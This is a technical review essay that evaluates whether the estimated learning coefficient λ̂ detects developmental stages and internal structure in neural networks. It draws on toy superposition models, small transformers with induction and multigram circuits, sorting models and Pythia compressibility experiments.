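The last two rows have the same λ, so a network could gain a sixth corner without changing the true coefficient, just as the 2×2 linear network could go from rank 1 to rank 2.

The square has no exact learning coefficient because its neighbouring arrows are at 90 degrees. Tilting two of them together causes interference and tilting them apart doesn't, so the loss curves differently on the two sides. For a network with four features, Chen and colleagues get 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 depending on the direction of approach. For six features they have only estimates. This is a problem because training spends much of its time near squares.

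Where theory supplies a value, the estimates of the learning coefficient λ are 6 to 17 per cent too high. Two of them exceed 9, the largest value λ can have at a minimum of the loss with 18 parameters. To get these estimates, Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions, over a hundredfold range, and discarded every sampling chain that spent more than 5 per cent of its steps below the starting loss.

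Without settings tuned to each polygon, the estimator can return a negative complexity. Training can settle at a damaged square even though it isn't a local minimum of the loss. If the step size is too large, the disturbed copies of the network move to a region with lower loss, so their average loss falls below L(w\*) and the estimate is negative. Chen and colleagues had to use one fixed setting during training because they couldn't know in advance which polygon a run would visit, and they got negative estimates for the most damaged squares. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly, with less degenerate ones scoring higher. That ranking is enough for comparing checkpoints, but the negative values undermine reading the estimate as a measure of complexity, even in a network with 18 parameters.

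### What λ̂ did during training

Chen and colleagues started 30 training runs near a square, a starting point chosen to make transitions easier to see. They estimated λ̂ after every 30 passes through the 1,000 training examples. In their main example, the network begins as a square with one dead corner, becomes a square with four working corners, and ends as a pentagon. The loss falls in steps, and λ̂ rises in steps at the same times.

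An appendix shows every run that had a transition, which is only seven of the 30 (eight if the main example comes from the same batch). Those seven runs contain nine transitions, and Chen and colleagues report that λ̂ jumped at every one, though they give no numerical criterion for a jump. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a detector that misses a quarter of all transitions would still catch nine in a row about one time in thirteen.

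They also trained 400 networks from more varied starting points. These too settled at loss levels that match polygons in the catalogue, and the polygons with lower loss had higher λ̂.

The same model allowed a test of the free-energy formula. With the values for the pentagon and the hexagon filled in, the number of examples at which Bayesian belief should move from the first to the second solves

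−0.02055 · n + 1.5 · log n + 2.75 = 0

which gives n ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled networks in proportion to their Bayesian probability, hexagons overtook pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is a real success for the theory, though the leading terms would not have managed it alone. The 2.75 comes from the prior, the spread of belief before any data, and without it the crossing falls at about 445.

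However, no training run went from pentagon to hexagon, the transition that theory predicts best. Chen and colleagues think gradient descent may make this transition, but rarely. They do propose that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

### Hits and false alarms

A researcher who can see the polygons can measure the hit rate, which is the share of polygon changes at which λ̂ moves. A researcher who has only the λ̂ curve must infer changes in the network from movements in λ̂. They also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of stretches without a change in which λ̂ moves anyway, because a curve that rises all the time has a perfect hit rate but is useless for finding transitions.

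The nine transitions support the claim that λ̂ moves when the structure changes. Reading λ̂ in a frontier model also requires knowing how often it moves when the structure doesn't change, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together determine how strongly a bend in the curve indicates a structural change. The 22 or 23 runs in which no transition occurred would have been the natural test of the false-alarm rate, but Chen and colleagues don't show them.

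We can expect some false alarms even here. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow can move within a region without affecting the output. If it moves to the edge of that region, some of the disturbed copies of the network will cross the edge and raise the average loss. λ̂ should then go up, although the network computes exactly what it did before. λ̂ would also jump if the sampler escaped from one checkpoint but not from the next.

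### Twenty seeds in a forum post

A recent forum post by one person, which has not been peer reviewed, tries to test the claim about false alarms. The author mentions a manuscript but doesn't link to it, and the post doesn't give the sampler settings or define "drift", the quantity behind its most damaging result. Its design therefore deserves more attention than its numbers.

The author trained two-dimensional superposition models from 20 random seeds at a sparsity of 0.7, meaning each feature is absent from 70 per cent of inputs. About a quarter of the runs showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth got stuck in a poor solution. The author takes this as a warning about earlier work that relied on single runs. But Chen and colleagues had already published a similar count, seven out of 30. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different starting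 points and definitions of a transition.

In the runs with a clean jump, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen checkpoints of the same run. This is weak evidence that the jump affects λ̂, because the jump comes late in training, and λ̂ would also be higher there if it simply rose throughout the run. For example, if λ̂ rose steadily from 0 to 10 and the jump came four fifths of the way through, λ̂ would be 8 at the jump and 5 at an average checkpoint. A comparison with checkpoints just before and after the jump would be more convincing.

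The jump is also a different event from the ones Chen and colleagues studied. The author tracked the effective rank of W, a measure of how evenly the arrows use the two dimensions, and looked for a rise from about 1.81 to 2.00. Every regular polygon uses both dimensions equally, so a square and a pentagon both have an effective rank of 2.00. The measure can therefore show lopsided arrows becoming more even, but not a square becoming a pentagon.

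λ̂ changed measurably only when the rank rose, long after features emerged at around step 700. This is a bad result for anyone hoping to interpret λ̂ in terms of circuits, because they want to detect when a network acquires a feature.

### Whether drift is a fair target

The author then trained models at other sparsities. At 0.3 the network keeps exactly two features and has no superposition, so the rank jump never happens. But λ̂ still drifted about three times as much as at 0.7. The author concludes that the drift mostly reflects the general course of training and that λ̂ does not track circuit formation.

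This is a fair objection to anyone who reads every rise in λ̂ as the formation of a circuit. But it is a poor test of the stage reading, because a network without superposition still learns. Elhage and colleagues found that when features are dense, the model gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the others. A network that starts from random weights has to learn this arrangement, and a measure of internal change should respond as it does. The author may be counting the learning of those two features as background.

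The comparison also uses data with different sparsity. Each feature is active in 70 per cent of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30 per cent at 0.7, so the loss is more sensitive to weight changes at 0.3. This can produce a difference in λ̂ because the sampler pulls the weights back towards their starting point, with strength γ. For example, the loss a · w², where a is the share of inputs in which the feature is active, has a true λ of 1/2 for any a. With nβ and γ both at 100, however, the estimate is 0.19 for a = 0.3 and 0.29 for a = 0.7. The post doesn't give its settings, so we can't tell whether this happened there, but a drift in λ̂ that is three times as large on different data need not mean that λ itself changed three times as much.

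Drift also adds up over a whole run, while people reading the curves look for bends. A long, slow climb makes bends harder to see but doesn't make them meaningless. A better control would be a stretch of training in which the arrows demonstrably do not move, such as the long plateaus in the runs that Chen and colleagues left out.

Even so, the post leaves a problem for anyone who sees λ̂ triple in a model they can't inspect. They can't tell whether the model gained a new structure or trained on data that moves λ̂ more.

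### The result depends on what counts as a transition

Lakkapragada (2025) ran into the problem of definition in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He borrowed a rule from chemistry, that a reaction's duration grows exponentially with its energy barrier, and tested whether the duration of a transition in training depends similarly on the change in free energy, which he calculated from the loss and λ̂. In modular addition he found a weak relation in the expected direction.

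He then trained 60 superposition models for 4,500 iterations each, estimating λ̂ at 100 checkpoints. To find the transitions, he smoothed the loss curve and picked out stretches that accounted for at least 10 per cent of the total drop in loss. The fitted line sloped opposite to the expected direction, although a cruder method without smoothing gave a slope in the expected direction. He calls the experiment inconclusive.

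In this model he could have read the transitions off the arrows. He used the loss curve instead, which is usually all a researcher has for a large model, and the choice of smoothing was enough to reverse the finding. His experiment shows that the hit rate and false-alarm rate for λ̂ would both depend on the rule for deciding when a transition took place. It doesn't measure either rate, because he never checked the transitions against the polygons.

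### Beyond the toy

Chen and colleagues write that λ̂ can in principle track the development of internal structure in any network, up to large language models. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious about their toy model and write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The polygons probably won't carry over to frontier models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features fall into separate, evenly spread groups if the network uses all of its capacity, which helps explain why the shapes are so regular. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the shapes change with a different training objective or with correlated features. Correlated data can produce clusters and cycles instead. Features of real text are certainly correlated, and nobody has catalogued the solutions for them.

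Differences between seeds may shrink as networks get larger. The forum author argues that if a tiny network gets stuck one time in five, large ones must depend far more on chance. But *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) covers much larger versions of the toy model, including one with 10,000 features and 200 hidden dimensions, and there the final losses of ten seeds differed too little to show up in a plot. The runs could still have reached those losses by different routes.

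A harder problem is that all nine transitions were already visible in the loss, as were the steps in Furman and Lau's linear networks. The essay *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* argues that transitions in larger models are probably common but "hidden", and proponents of λ̂ want it for these hidden transitions.

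## A three-million-parameter language model with known attention circuits

Testing λ̂ on hidden transitions requires a network whose changes barely show in its loss but whose internal mechanisms researchers have identified. Small language models nearly meet these conditions, since they train on real text and researchers had found a circuit in them before anyone estimated their λ̂.

These models are transformers, like today's large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. At each position, each of its attention heads assigns a weight to every token so far and brings in information mainly from the tokens with high weights. The head is said to attend to those tokens. Most transformers also contain layers of ordinary neurons. The language models in this section omit these layers, which makes them easier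 to analyze, and have eight attention heads in each layer.

### How the induction circuit works

Researchers at Anthropic found that two-layer models of this kind learn to continue sequences that occurred earlier in the same text. The components that do this form the induction circuit. Suppose a story contains the name Dursley, which the model receives as the tokens D, urs and ley. When D appears again later, the circuit predicts urs in three steps.

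1. At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before and stores a record of it at the current position. The first urs now carries the information that D came before it.
2. At the second D, an induction head in the second layer attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current token. That position is the first urs.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, urs, into the prediction.

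The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works for names that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the previous-token head has to write its records before the induction head can use them. With this circuit, the model predicts better late in a text than early on, since there is more to copy from. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from the text it is given without any change to its weights. They have also found induction heads in much larger models.

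### Five stages from one curve

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 3.4 million parameters for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens of text. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor, while estimating λ̂ across the checkpoints took about 200 hours.

The researchers used the λ̂ curve to define the stages. They smoothed it, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The boundary is clear where the curve turns from rising to falling, but where it only levels off during a rise, the analyst has to choose how small a slope counts as nearly zero. The result also depends on the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing. Once these settings are fixed, a program can find the boundaries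 without further judgment.

Hoogland and his co-authors then looked for changes in the model that matched the boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | λ̂ | Change found by other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | The model starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
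| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | noisy | None found |

For LM1, they counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The model's predictions matched these frequencies best around step 900. For LM2, they removed the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards.

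The evidence for the induction circuit is more direct. The model was given thousands of random token sequences to measure how strongly each head attended to the previous token or to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. Because the sequences were random, a head could not score well by knowing common phrases. Attention to the previous token rose through LM3 and LM4 in two first-layer heads, and attention to the earlier occurrence rose during LM4 in two second-layer heads. In-context learning was measured as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. This difference dropped as the induction heads formed.

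In LM3, however, λ̂ falls while the model acquires the first half of the circuit. If λ̂ measures complexity, the model becomes simpler during this stage. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be the reason but leave the question open. Someone who had only the λ̂ curve and expected a new circuit to add complexity would have looked for the circuit in the wrong part of training.

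Five runs with different random seeds all went through LM1 to LM4. In three of them, the rule also split LM5 into further stages, but the late estimates are so noisy that the team draws no conclusions from this, and the curve is of little use for the last two thirds of training. To keep the model small, the team cut its vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which makes each pair of tokens more frequent. They think this may have made the pause at step 900 more prominent, so it could be fainter in a model with a normal vocabulary.

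### A regression model that became simpler and more fragile

The team also trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on an arithmetic task. The model receives up to eight points from a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and has to predict y for a new x. The team again used λ̂ to divide training into five stages. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to answer zero, the best guess if it ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it had learned to infer the rule from them. λ̂ then fell for 280,000 steps, in two stages divided at step 126,000, and the team found no significant change after that.

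While λ̂ fell, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, shrank towards zero. This could explain part of the fall. A weight whose effect is always multiplied by zero can change without affecting the model's output, and each such weight can lower λ by 1/2. But as Hoogland and colleagues note, this argument requires the normalisation weights to reach exactly zero, and in practice they only get close. Vaintrob's objection about exact zeros also applies here.

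### Measuring one head at a time

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimates a restricted LLC for each of the language model's sixteen heads, with the other weights frozen.

To identify each head's function without using λ̂, the researchers disabled the head by replacing its output with its average output. They then took the 1,000 predictions that worsened most and sorted them by pattern. Some heads turned out to be previous-token or induction heads. Most of the others had memorised multigrams, which are common token sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent, such as "prevent … from". A few of these specialised in closing brackets and quotation marks.

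The heads' λ̂ curves formed groups that matched these types, and a standard clustering algorithm given only the curves found the same groups. Among the multigram heads, those that had memorised more sequences had higher λ̂ at the end of training. The correlation was strong (r² of about 0.8 in each layer), though a layer has only eight heads. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, had lower λ̂.

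This is good evidence for link 2 in single components. But the names of the groups came from disabling heads. From the curves alone, one could tell that two second-layer heads develop alike, but not that they continue repeated text. Hoogland also told AXRP that he thinks many other techniques could sort the heads into the same clusters.

Wang and colleagues also measured λ̂ on computer code. Because code is repetitive, they expected λ̂ to be higher on code than on general text for induction heads, and lower for heads that had memorised phrases uncommon in code. Both results matched their expectations. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same λ̂ on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code. From this the team predicted that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. They then examined the predictions that worsened most when they disabled each head. Those for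 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, although the team judged this by reading examples.

The curves on code also peaked at different times, which suggested that 1:7 had formed several thousand steps before 1:6. To check, the team disabled each head in turn and tracked in-context learning with the other. With 1:7 disabled, in-context learning improved when the curve for 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 disabled, it improved when the curve for 1:7 peaked. This comes close to reading a circuit from the curve, since the peak showed when a particular head formed. However, the team already knew that both were induction heads, and chose code because induction heads are useful there.

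### How the multigram circuit came to light

The same study found a circuit that nobody had described before. A one-layer model can memorise simple multigrams, but more complex ones, such as a quotation inside brackets, may need heads in two layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that this cooperation would displace some of the simple multigrams.

They therefore trained a one-layer model and used its predictions as the data for estimating each head's λ̂ in the two-layer model. This estimate reflects how much a head contributes to patterns that one layer can handle. During LM3, it began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for those in the second. The first-layer heads seemed to be losing simple patterns. This may also help explain the puzzling fall of λ̂ for the whole model in LM3, though they do not test that.

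The confirmation came from other methods. At step 8,500, the first-layer head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, disabling it mainly made the model worse at closing brackets, which the second-layer head 1:5 also did. The team then altered only the signals passing from the first-layer multigram heads to 1:5. For quotations nested inside brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time expected from the λ̂ curves. For simple brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. The overlap between the internal directions that the first-layer heads write to and those that the second-layer heads read from also grew during LM4.

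λ̂ gave them a lead that other methods then confirmed. In his AXRP interview, Hoogland described the apparent movement of information from one layer to the other as the kind of signal that "can set you off", and said he expects to see more such signals in larger models. He added that the team still doesn't fully understand this small one.

### The estimate's settings can move a stage

The full-model curves in Wang and colleagues show how much the stages depend on the settings. The formula for λ̂ multiplies the rise in loss by nβ. With five million training examples, the standard setting would make nβ about 320,000. Sampling at that value requires very small steps and long runs, so Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100, which lowers nβ to the low twenties.

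At that resolution, rare abilities barely affect the estimated learning coefficient, λ̂. If an ability lowers the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand, losing it raises the average loss by 0.005. That adds only about 0.1 to λ̂, while the estimates for single heads in this model reach the tens.

Wang and colleagues raised nβ from 23 to 30 and estimated λ̂ for the whole model on stories, scientific abstracts, several human languages and computer code. Most of the curves looked like the original shifted up or down. But the fall in λ̂ that defines LM3 flattened out on many datasets, and on the others it ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They think the higher nβ is a more likely cause of these differences than the new data. If so, raising nβ by about 30% made a 2,000-step stage start about 1,000 steps earlier.

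### Two heads that learn to sort

Researchers can see the heads' behaviour directly in a simpler transformer. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The model writes the sorted list one number at a time. After writing 3, for example, it attends to the smallest number in the list that is greater than 3 and copies it. Researchers can multiply each head's weights to get two tables, one showing which numbers the head attends to and the other which numbers it copies, and inspect both at every checkpoint.

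λ̂ rose steeply as the model learned to sort, then levelled off while both heads copied some of the same numbers. It fell as the heads divided the number range between them. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, the model went on to a different arrangement, in which one head copied all the numbers and the other slightly suppressed the copying. λ̂ was lower in this arrangement than when the heads divided the range. Researchers had seen the same arrangement, called copy suppression, in GPT-2.

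λ̂ did better here than a cruder measure of complexity, the total rank of the heads' tables. In a variant without layer normalisation, the rank dropped while the model still got only 20 per cent of its answers right. λ̂ fell later, when the heads divided the range.

But Urdshals and Urdshals set the stage boundaries partly by looking at the tables, so this was not a blind test of the stage reading. They say they would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap if they had used only the high and low points of the curves, as Hoogland's team does. λ̂ is nearly flat during that stage, and a method that treats plateaus as boundaries cannot identify a plateau as a stage.

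λ̂ also fell slightly in a model trained with only one head, which has no second head to share the range with. A small fall therefore doesn't show that heads have specialised. The superposition experiments lacked this kind of control.

The sorting and regression models count against treating a fall in complexity, as measured by λ̂, as a sign that a model is learning to generalise. In modular addition, λ̂ was lower for a general method than for memorisation. But the sorting model with the lowest λ̂ did considerably worse on lists with wider gaps between the numbers, and the regression model became more fragile on unusual inputs while its λ̂ fell. Both had settled on simpler solutions that suited their training data more narrowly.

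### How independent the checks were

The induction circuit is the strongest part of the evidence from the language model, because researchers at Anthropic had described it and defined its scores before this work, without trying to fit a λ̂ curve. Hoogland and colleagues chose their architecture so that they could compare their results with the earlier research.

The match between stages and changes is weaker evidence. The team first drew the stage boundaries from the λ̂ curve, then searched for changes that coincided with them. With enough scores to choose from, some will match by chance. Suppose the bends in various scores are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000, and a bend counts as a match if it lies within a factor of 1.25 of a boundary. About a quarter of the bends would then match one of the four boundaries, even if they were unrelated to λ̂. The real agreement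 is probably better than that, but the paper doesn't say how many scores the team tried.

Some changes also do not line up with the stages. The heads that later form the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns changed. In the regression model, performance on extreme inputs suggests further stages that the λ̂ curve does not separate. The team says only that stages and changes "roughly coincided", and that its interpretations apply to the particular runs it analysed. The additional seeds showed that the λ̂ stages recur, but not that the circuits form at the same boundaries each time.

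Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, which serves as a useful control. It learned token pairs and began to use positions at step 900, the same step as the two-layer model. This was the first boundary on the λ̂ curve in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, where λ̂ had already peaked at around step 400 and then dropped until step 900. The team did not closely investigate why. A one-layer model can't build an induction circuit, so a drop in λ̂ does not show that one is forming. Someone reading only the curve would also have reported a stage that nobody can match to a known change.

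The tests on individual heads are more convincing because they could have failed. λ̂ on code suggested that head 1:6 was specialised and that head 1:7 had formed first, and disabling the heads could have contradicted either claim. The multigram circuit's test could also have failed. But these tests still come from a small group, since all three papers have authors at Timaeus, which promotes the method.

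### Whether any measure would have found the stages

In an online exchange in 2024, a sceptic argued that the stages of the small language model would show up on almost any test for large changes in a network, such as checking what the model does well at each checkpoint. The sceptic accepted that the theory had made some correct predictions but saw no evidence that it was useful.

The sceptic also offered a simpler explanation for the stages. If an ability depends on two components that are useless without each other, training improves each one slowly while the other is weak. Progress starts slowly, speeds up as both improve, and then levels off. For example, if the output depends on a product a · b, the gradient for a is proportional to b. In the language model, an induction head is useless until a previous-token head exists, and a previous-token head depends on information about token positions.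 The order in which the model acquires these parts would then explain the stages without any theory of λ. The sceptic doubted that this would carry over to the abilities that matter for safety, which are probably spread over many parameters and involve very many small changes.

Murfet replied that in mid-2023, before the experiments, he had used the free-energy formula to predict something less obvious, namely stages in which the loss stays fairly steady while λ̂ falls. The team then found one such stage in the language model (LM3) and two in the regression model. He conceded that some other measurement, such as the size of the normalisation weights, probably reflects each of these changes. But a researcher could track thousands of quantities, and he asked how anyone would know in advance which ones mattered.

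The prediction deserves some credit, but the formula supports only part of it. When two solutions have equal loss, the formula does favour a move to the one with the lower λ. However, it favours that solution at every number of examples, and the advantage grows with more data, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would never have settled on the more complex one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and call a full account of the falling stages an open problem. The prediction also covered only whether such stages would occur, not when they would come or what would change in the network.

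The loss was more informative in some examples than in others. It clearly shows the start of the regression model's first falling stage, and in the sorting model, the loss on the training distribution fell along with λ̂. The best candidates for changes not visible in the loss are therefore LM3 and the regression model's later falling stage, LR4, which runs from step 126,000 to 320,000.

Murfet singled out LR4 because it seems not to show up in the Hessian, the table of the loss function's second derivatives. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared λ̂ with two measures of curvature taken from the Hessian and concluded that these revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. In LR4, λ̂ fell while the curvature rose, so the two measure different things. But the curvature began to rise at about step 120,000, very close to the start of LR4 on the λ̂ curve, so someone watching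 only the curvature would have noticed a change there. The comparison covers one small model and one family of alternatives to λ̂, and it leaves out the direct tests of ability that the sceptic had in mind.

The multigram circuit is a better answer to the sceptic than the Hessian comparison, because researchers used λ̂ to find a structure they had not known to test for. They needed both estimates for individual heads and a one-layer reference model, because the λ̂ curve for the whole model would not have been enough.

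Murfet also predicted in the exchange that components whose λ̂ has risen and then fallen should resist change in later training. The sorting model gives mixed results. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the model that had reached copy suppression further on lists with wider gaps, it kept its arrangement. They suspect that its low λ̂ makes the arrangement harder to leave. But a model whose heads had divided the number range, also after a fall in λ̂, did switch to copy suppression when they trained it on the closely spaced lists.

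## The Pythia models and other open training checkpoints

Hoogland and colleagues trained their own small language model, so they could save as many checkpoints as they wanted. Few research groups can afford to do that for a model a thousand times larger, so most depend on checkpoints that others publish. The main source is Pythia, a set of models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released with their checkpoints and training data. Researchers have estimated λ̂ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, about two thousand times the size of the small model.

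### What the open suites contain

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. All models in a set were trained on the same text in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, a total of 300 billion tokens.

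Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. One was saved before training, ten after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and the other 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. The suite has since gained models with 14 and 31 million parameters, which *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) lists among the available sizes.

A single run per size can't show whether a bend in a curve would recur in a second run. Researchers have therefore trained nine more runs, called PolyPythias, from different random seeds for each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used these runs and their own suite, Parc, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Parc contains a Pythia-style transformer and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, with six seeds of each and 73 checkpoints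 per run. Its runs last only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

Michaelov and co-authors found the same order of learning in every suite. A model's predictions first resemble plain word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. The small language model went through a similar progression in stages LM1 and LM2, so this part of its development probably also occurs in models with billions of parameters.

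OLMo is another model family with public checkpoints. Researchers chose not to use it in 2024 because some checkpoints were missing, but they now do. For example, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares when the induction circuit appears in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models of about a billion parameters.

### Compressibility as a second measurement

Nobody knows the true λ of a Pythia model, so *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) instead compares λ̂ with how much a model can be compressed before its loss rises too far. A simpler solution should tolerate coarser weights.

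The theoretical basis is describing a dataset in two parts, first a model and then the data encoded using that model. A more complex model lengthens the first part and shortens the second. Urdshals and his co-authors prove that there is a two-part code whose average length exceeds the shortest possible by only about λ · log n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of data points. With a million data points, this excess is about 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters and about 2,000 bits for a singular model of the same size with λ = 100.

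The proof assumes that the model can represent the data exactly and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They get around it by treating each full context window of text as one data point.

To measure compressibility, they mainly used quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They picked the range of values that did the least damage, then looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A rise of 0.5 divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.6. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply there.

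The experiment covered Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Later checkpoints are missing because the original training runs appear to have become unstable. The critical number of levels rose almost linearly with λ̂. For selected ranges of checkpoints, R² was at least 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variation. Other ways of damaging the weights gave weaker results.

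| Change to the weights | Quantity measured | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, range chosen to limit damage | Fewest levels | Rises in a line over selected checkpoints, R² ≥ 0.98 |
| Rounding, range set by the largest weight | Fewest levels | Rises, with poorer linear fits |
| Factorisation into smaller matrices | Smallest share of parameters kept | Mostly rises, flat late in training at 6.9 billion parameters |
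| Noise in proportion to each weight | Most noise tolerated | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Equal noise on every weight | Most noise tolerated | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss | Curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues offer the quantisation result as an independent check that λ̂ captures something meaningful at this scale. They say the informal match between compressibility and complexity is consistent with λ̂. They also say the main limits of the work are that λ̂ is sensitive to its settings and is likely some distance from the true λ. Four of the five authors are at Timaeus, and the fifth is at the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the project.

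### Levels, bits and the tolerance

The proof doesn't cover rounding. For that, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument, which compares the volume of one cell of the rounding grid with the volume of nearby weights that stay within the tolerance ε. For a model with d parameters, the argument gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels, so if bits rise linearly with λ, levels rise exponentially. The plots instead fit straight lines to the levels. This mismatch is less serious than it sounds, because a gentle exponential looks much like a line. Even if the number of levels tripled along an exact exponential curve, a straight line fitted to it would have an R² of 0.98, so we can't tell from the fits which of the two relations holds.

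A bigger problem is that the formula predicts too few bits per weight. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and the formula reduces to λ/d. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, while even a choice between two values takes a whole bit. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a λ̂ of 500 would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight.

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the loss on mathematics, code and question answering. The loss rose a lot at 3 bits per weight but only slightly at 4 bits or more.

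The formula fails at this tolerance because it describes the limit as ε shrinks to zero and leaves out the constant c from the volume law, which stops mattering only in that limit. The comparison of volumes also allows rounding that is too coarse. For the loss w₁² with ε = 0.0001, the good weights form a strip of area 0.04, so the comparison allows square cells with sides of 0.2. But the strip is only 0.02 wide, and rounding w₁ to a grid that coarse can push the loss well past the tolerance. An ideal code would use many bits for w₁ and almost none for the free weight w₂. Ordinary rounding uses the same number for both, so it gains little from the freedom that λ measures.

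So the experiment tests only whether models with a higher λ̂ need finer rounding. The formula does make one numerical prediction that doesn't depend on the missing constant. Halving the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.25 should double the slope of bits against λ. Urdshals and colleagues repeated the measurement at several tolerances and report that the curves look alike, but they don't report the slopes in bits.

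### Training time as a rival explanation

Both λ̂ and the critical number of levels rise during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical number of levels against the training step and got curves much like those against λ̂. They say this is expected because λ̂ increases with the step. The step therefore predicts the critical number of levels about as well as λ̂ does, so the fit gives little reason to think that λ̂ carries information beyond the step.

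The choice of checkpoints adds to the doubt. The lines run through only some of the points, and the paper doesn't give a rule for choosing them. This matters because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a suitably chosen stretch.

How much a model has learned may also affect both measurements. A model that has learned little already predicts badly, so rounding or the sampler's noise can raise its loss less than it can raise a well-trained model's. Both measurements disturb the weights and record the same loss, and in that respect they are less independent than λ̂ and a traced circuit.

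Training time helps predict compression damage even without λ̂. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict how much the loss would rise when they deleted small weights from Pythia models. Adding the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the starting loss as inputs cut the average error from 0.41 to 0.25 for mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.29 for code, but raised it from 0.50 to 0.81 for question answering. To show its value, λ̂ would have to predict the damage better than these simple inputs do. The question-answering result also suggests that no single number for the whole model can describe how well it compresses on every kind of text.

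The PolyPythias would allow a fairer test. At step 50,000, the ten runs of the 160-million-parameter model have all trained for equally long, so differences in λ̂ between them can't come from training time. If the runs with a higher λ̂ also needed more levels, the case for λ̂ would be much stronger. With only ten runs, though, a correlation below about 0.63 could easily be chance. One could also check in the existing data whether an unusually large rise in λ̂ between two neighbouring checkpoints comes with an unusually large rise in levels.

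### Estimates in the hundreds

For models with millions to billions of parameters, λ̂ was on the order of hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic and list them among the serious problems of current practice. By the rule that λ is half the number of independent conditions on the weights, a λ of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would mean that only 1,000 directions in weight space matter.

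The sampler settings probably explain much of this. The sampler was preconditioned SGLD, a type that Hitchcock and Hoogland found more reliable than plain SGLD. It ran four chains with γ at 300 and nβ at 30, each for 200 steps on models below a billion parameters and 100 steps on larger ones. Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps for their largest linear networks, so these estimates may well be too low.

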